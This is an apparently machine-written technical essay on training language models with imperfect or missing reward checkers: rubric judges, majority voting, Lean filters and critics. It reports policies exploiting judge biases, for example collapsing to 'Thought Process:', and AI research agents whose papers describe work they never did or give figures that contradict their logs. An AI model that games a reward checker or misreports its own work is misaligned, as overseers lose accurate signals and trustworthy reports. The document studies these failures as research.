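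The second method needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 20 percent, accepted outputs get a weight of 0.2 and rejected outputs get −0.8. The weights of right outputs then average zero, and the weights of wrong outputs average −J, which is −0.7 here. Making wrong outputs less probable makes right ones more probable, so on average the policy moves in the same direction as with a perfect checker, but more slowly.

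To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of rejected answers to Xu and colleagues' small checker. The second method raised four models' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected rule-based reward. Accepting the answers that the small checker approved, without the correction, lowered the average for three of the four models, compared with the rule alone.

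These corrections assume that the errors are close to random. Gupta and Joshi report that the second method failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. They also report that nobody has tested either method on exploitable errors. The false-positive rate also changes as a policy learns to exploit the checker, so an estimate from the start of the run soon becomes wrong.

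A trainer can look for exploitable errors before the policy finds them, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with their prepared explanations. Zhang audited tests in a similar way, taking 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count closely predicted which tasks would later reward false positives. Both audits require something more accurate than the checker being audited, and trainers often don't have it.

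If an accurate checker exists but takes too many resources to use at every step, a trainer can use it at some of them. Egashira and colleagues found that using an exact checker at every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. Once every output contains the trigger, the faulty checker accepts all of them, so the policy learns only from the exact steps. The "python" fault was harder to repair because the policy kept learning bad arithmetic between exact steps. Training still collapsed with an exact checker at every tenth step, and preventing the collapse required one at every second step.

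In most of these runs, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. Opening with "Certainly" is harmless, but the exact checker tested only the final number, so a harmful habit could also have survived as long as that number was correct.

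## Training on tasks that have no certificate

Researchers could measure how much damage a faulty checker did on sums and access rules because those tasks also have exact checkers. Nobody has an exact checker for a short story, a business plan or medical advice. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, an essay on what AI still does badly, treats the lack of one as a hard limit on training. It argues that training can build "objective intelligence", which solves problems with verifiable answers, but not the "subjective intelligence" that good writing also needs. If that is right, RLVR will help little outside mathematics, code and puzzles.

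Trainers have several substitutes for a missing checker, and how well one works depends partly on why the checker is missing.

### No shared standard, no timely answer or no program

Majumdar classes creative writing as unverifiable because two careful readers can disagree about a short story's ending without either being wrong. Any single reward for stories therefore has to reflect one person's taste or an average of many people's.

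A forecast has a clear standard, but it can be graded only after the event, and a trainer can't wait a year to grade each of several million outputs. Questions about past events avoid the wait because the outcome is already known, provided the model hasn't read about it. Business plans are harder to grade, since a company carries out only one plan and never learns how the others would have done. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes the worst result as a plan that is "persuasive and full of holes".

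A simulator can shorten the wait for a result. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, a test from Princeton University in which an AI agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Most models went bankrupt, and a simple rule without any AI beat nearly all of them. The score is the cash left at the end, which a program can read instantly. But it reflects hundreds of decisions, and some mistakes show up only weeks later, when customers leave. A clear score can therefore give little guidance about which decision was wrong.

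Experts can judge medical advice and proofs written in ordinary language right away, and they often agree, but no program can do the same. There are far too few experts to judge millions of outputs, so most of the substitutes below are meant to replace expert judgment.

### Rubrics scored by a language model

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

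(weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight

Suppose a question about chest pain has three grading criteria. Telling the reader when to call an ambulance has weight 5, naming two possible causes has weight 3, and recommending antibiotics without a diagnosis is an undesired feature with weight 2. A response that says when to call an ambulance, names one possible cause and doesn't recommend antibiotics earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the judge mistakenly gives it credit for naming two causes, it earns 1.

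In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often training exploits such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models provided the reference. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 82.9 percent of the time and the strong judge 92.1 percent.

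Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was the one in the example, where the judge gave credit for a response that contained only one of the two things the criterion asked for. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

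A better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics didn't fully specify what makes a response good. When the panel models compared medical responses using the rubric, they chose the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric they chose the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

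About 90 percent of the rubrics' total weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead. This imbalance may be why the policy wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rebalanced rubrics.

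The judges without the rubric may also have been too harsh on long answers. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the strong judge improved until the end of training, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what a response contains. No doctors compared the two models' answers as a whole, and the opinions of three language models aren't independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models used as judges amount to only about two independent votes.

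Judges also make errors that don't come from the rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe language models that approved a response consisting only of a colon. In one training run against a judge with this kind of weakness, 94 percent of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight known biases in judges to see whether policies would find them. According to the survey, the policies found six, after 68 to 478 training steps, and the biases least connected to the task took longest to find.

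The same thing can happen in creative writing, where it is harder to notice. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited every judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first. Policies trained against judges that did reason produced outputs that also fooled the stronger reference model. One such policy won 89.6 percent of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that language models score. An exact checker would catch a wrong sum that fooled a judge, but the only further check on a story is to ask human readers.

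### Majority vote as the label

Some methods use no judge. The model being trained answers a question several times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and every output that agrees with it earns a reward of 1. This requires no experts or answer key, but the answers must be short enough to compare.

Most rewards can be correct even when many of the labels are wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, eight outputs give 15, 15, 12, 9, 7, 3, 20 and 31, and the label is 15. The two outputs of 15 wrongly earn a reward and the 12 wrongly earns nothing, but the other five outputs correctly earn nothing, so five of the eight rewards are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37 percent of the labels were correct at the start of training but 92 percent of the rewards were.

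Training destroys this advantage by making the outputs agree. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized policy that fully optimizes the reward in each round, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous round's policy. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and 40 percent of the outputs say 15, the share rises to 64, 83 and 93 percent over the next three rounds. By then a typical group contains seven 15s and perhaps one 12, and all eight verdicts are wrong.

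Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues proved that it reaches the same result if every update raises the majority answer's probability and the majority answer never changes. The policy ends up always giving the answer that was most likely at the start. This helps if that answer was right and makes the error permanent if it was wrong. The policy can therefore exploit a reward for agreement without any special trick.

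Their experiments followed this pattern. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, at first improved at least as fast when rewarded by majority vote as when rewarded by an answer key. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. In one run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. The most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000.

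They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Training on six problems where most of the rewarded outputs were wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. As with random rewards, some of the improvement must come from abilities the model already had.

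The number of training problems strongly affects whether the model learns to hack the reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites stable training on up to 128 problems and consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. Its explanation is that a change that helps with one problem is reinforced only by that problem, while a general bias, such as a preference for a certain number, is reinforced by all of them at once. The bias therefore grows stronger with more problems, until in the extreme case the model gives the same answer to everything and earns full reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly argues that the outcome depends on whether the voting errors in a batch share a common component.

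Majority voting can be useful on small sets. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, though this model may have seen older test problems. They also report that, across three models, the models stopped solving 21.6 percent of the problems after training and newly solved 0.7 percent. This loss is easy to miss because average first-attempt accuracy held steady or rose.

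### A Lean filter on the majority answer

A small amount of outside checking can stop the errors from reinforcing themselves. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen problems didn't help.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean instead of people. The policy writes eight outputs, and a vote picks one candidate answer. Other language models translate the problem and this answer into a formal statement and try to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, the outputs with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

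When no proof is found, the answer may be wrong, the translation may have failed, or the prover may have been too weak. The method then stops rewarding the majority answer and gives each remaining answer a small reward that depends on its popularity among the rest. If four outputs agree and the other four are all different, the four that agree get −0.0025 and the others get +0.0025. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these values into advantages of about −1 and +1, so the policy moves away from the unproved majority answer.

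The researchers trained three models on 7,500 competition problems without using the stored answers. The table gives the average score, in percent, on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, instruction-following and general knowledge.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
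| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Lean filter, majority rewarded if there is no proof | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Lean filter, no reward if there is no proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Lean filter, other answers rewarded if there is no proof | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

The full method matched the answer key on all three models. If the majority answer earns 1 with or without a proof, however, Lean's verdict has no effect, and the method as described is plain majority voting. Yet the table's rows for the two methods differ by 4.4, 0.4 and 7.3 points. Either the runs differed in some way that Chen and colleagues don't describe, or majority voting collapses at unpredictable times. Stable methods may vary less from run to run, but a difference of 0.16 points between the filter and the answer key means little.

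The filter isn't as reliable as Lean itself. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 percent were correct, compared with 75.9 percent for a language model used as a judge. The errors came from steps before the proof, such as faulty translations, not from the kernel. Translation also limits how many problems the method can cover. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a similar system failed to produce any formal statement for 52.8 percent of the distinct answers it received, and only 10 percent ended with a proof. Many of the answers without a proof were presumably wrong and should not have had one, but the system should have produced formal statements for wrong answers too.

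This experiment shows that training can work without an answer key when a proof checker is available. The approach doesn't help with tasks that have no formal version.

### The probability of a reference answer

In chemistry, law or history, trainers often have a correct answer but no program that can recognize it when it is worded differently. For example, if the answer key reads "no consideration" and a model writes "because the contract lacked consideration", the program would have to determine whether the two answers match.

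*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFree, a method that avoids comparing the policy's answer with the reference answer. The policy writes its reasoning, z, and VeriFree then replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer, y*. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to y* after that reasoning.

If only one string counts as correct, this has the same average effect as ordinary RLVR. After reasoning z, the policy gives each possible answer y with probability π(y | x, z). An exact-match checker pays 1 for y* and 0 for everything else, so the expected reward is

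sum over y of π(y | x, z) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = π(y* | x, z)

If a policy has a 70 percent chance of giving the reference answer, a checker gives it a reward of 1 on about 70 percent of attempts and 0 on the rest. VeriFree gives it 0.7 every time, which removes some of the randomness from training. But VeriFree has the same false negatives as exact matching. If the reference is "8/5" and the policy writes "1.6" another 20 percent of the time, it gets no credit for those answers.

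The table shows the percent accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model using a language model to check its answers against the key.

| Subject | Before training | Trained with a model as checker | Trained with VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
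| Law | 31.4 | 35.4 | 37.3 |
| Health | 60.4 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| Philosophy | 48.7 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| History | 47.2 | 54.3 | 54.6 |

Both methods improved results well outside mathematics and code. This is evidence against the strong claim that such training works only where a program can check the answer. But the tasks were narrow. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens, and they tested the model on multiple-choice questions. A good answer in philosophy is usually an argument, and no single reference text could represent every good answer.

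Long answers are also a problem because an answer's probability shrinks with each added token. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.12. RLPR, a related method, uses the average probability per token, which is still 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that RLPR scores a right answer to a general question above a wrong one about 90 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a model used as a checker and 61 percent for a rule-based checker. Correct paraphrases still tend to get too little credit.

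### A critic that names one fault

A long text may contain dozens of claims, so checking every claim in each output takes many lookups. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second language model, the critic, to name the one claim in the writer model's text that is most likely to be wrong. An outside check then tests only that claim. If it is wrong, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the writer earns 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

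Suppose the writer produces a biography with 25 facts, one of which is a wrong birth year. A random check finds the error one time in 25, so the writer would usually earn a full reward. A critic that has learned where the writer tends to go wrong may pick the birth year at once. Formally, a text is correct if even its worst claim passes,

reward = the minimum, over all claims c, of R(c)

where R(c) is 1 if claim c is true and 0 if it is false. The critic's job is to find the minimum without checking everything.

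With a critic, the checker judges a small, checkable claim instead of the whole output. Like a test suite, this check can show that an output is wrong but can't prove it right. Unlike a fixed test suite, the critic adapts as the writer changes.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies of 120 people, with an outside check that automatically compared facts with Wikipedia. In its biographies of 50 other people, 88.9 percent of the facts were correct, up from 65.3 percent before training. Training with a method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training with a general reward model and no fact-checking reached 72.3 percent. Wu and colleagues' method uses a critic, which also helped with code, where it proposes test cases.

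The method needs an outside check that can show whether the critic's objection is correct. A trainer can look up a birth year on Wikipedia, or run a program on a test case if the correct result is known. There is nothing to look up if the critic objects that a story's ending feels unearned. Many individual claims in medical advice can be checked against the literature, so a trainer could use a critic to penalize false statements that the rubrics let through, but the critic would not penalize an entirely accurate answer that failed to address the patient's question.

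### Proofs in ordinary language

Informal proofs are the best evidence against a sharp boundary. In 2024, AlphaProof needed people to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary language and scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result noted in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. No program could have checked those proofs. But the score doesn't show how the model learned to write them, and training on problems with answer keys may have helped a great deal.

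DeepSeek trained a language model to grade written proofs and used its grades as rewards in training DeepSeekMath-V2. In their paper, He and colleagues group this system with methods that use compilers and proof checkers. They expect such methods to keep working because a compiler doesn't get worse at checking as the policy improves. That argument holds for the proof checker Lean but not for a trained grader, because a stronger policy may make errors that were absent from the grader's training data.

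Proofs are nevertheless easier to grade than most prose. Mathematicians agree on what a valid step is, and a grader that rejects a proof can cite a specific line. An expert can usually check that line quickly, as with the critic's accusations, so the grader's trainers can correct its mistakes with reasonable effort.

A grader fails on questions beyond its knowledge. *Trust but Verify* had one language model defend its answer while a second questioned it, without further training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 84.2 percent of the answers that survived unchanged were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, the answers that weaker pairs of models accepted were sometimes no more accurate than the ones they rejected, or even less accurate. With such a grader, J would be zero or negative. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges of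 at most 81 percent accuracy made the policy worse, while judges of at least 92 percent accuracy improved it.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Trainers might not need a reward for every task if skills learned in mathematics and code also help elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested this incidentally by training only on mathematical problems and measuring performance on other tasks. With an answer key as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.4 to 53.7 percent on CRUX, a benchmark about code. Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 33.6 to 39.4 percent on MMLU-Pro. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 54.4 to 50.2 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

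Some of the gains may have little to do with reasoning. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics scored higher than the original in law (30.5 against 25.1 percent) and philosophy (41.9 against 34.7), but lower in mathematics (52.0 against 59.5). The training probably changed how the model handles multiple-choice questions in general.

All of these benchmarks have answer keys or programs that score them. They show transfer from one checkable task to another, so they give little evidence of transfer to writing stories or business plans. To measure that, someone would have to pay people to judge the outputs without telling them which model wrote each one.

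### A "growing chasm"?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they worry that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verifiable results, so progress on these tasks may be a poor guide to progress on others.

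Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from July 2026. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on each. The people who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with one additional run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

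The agents did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments. Their papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre", and the other objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. The agents spent less than half of their budget. Their own automated reviews had raised many of the same problems, but the agents failed to act on that criticism.

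Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading a machine's attempt at their own question. Both companies have since released stronger models, and a larger test included some of them. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from physics, chemistry, materials science and quantum computing. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 papers free of violations, but it also judged the papers. The scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

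In many of those failures, the papers described work that the systems hadn't done, or gave figures that contradicted the systems' logs. These errors had little to do with taste or judgment. A program could detect at least some of them, and a trainer could penalize them. Part of the gap on open-ended tasks may therefore come from checkable requirements that nobody has yet built into a reward.

Other measurements from 2026 don't divide neatly between tasks with certificates and tasks without them either. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Hall, Hooker and colleagues argue that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI can do, because they favor short tasks with automatic grading. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where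 some login details were stored.

OpenAI's figures for its own research staff partly run counter to the claimed gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October 2026, agents completed 69 percent of communication tasks and 58 percent of analytical tasks without help, but 43 percent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure and 25 percent of those that involved writing software to run models. Software is easier to test than a memo, but the tasks also differed in difficulty, and people may accept a mediocre memo more readily than a program that crashes.

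A clear check isn't enough for good performance, either. The time on an analog clock is easy to verify, and a program can draw as many labeled clocks as a trainer wants. Yet the AI Index covered by R&D World reports that the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes a different explanation for the unevenness: models lack abilities such as monitoring their own thinking and switching strategies because text and other records of behavior contain too little information about these abilities. An agent that keeps pursuing a dead end despite its own critical reviews fits this explanation and the missing-rewards explanation equally well. Researchers could separate the two by giving agents equally long projects, some with an automatic score and some without. If agents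 that could see a score abandoned dead ends just as rarely as those that couldn't, the lack of a checker would not be the main cause.
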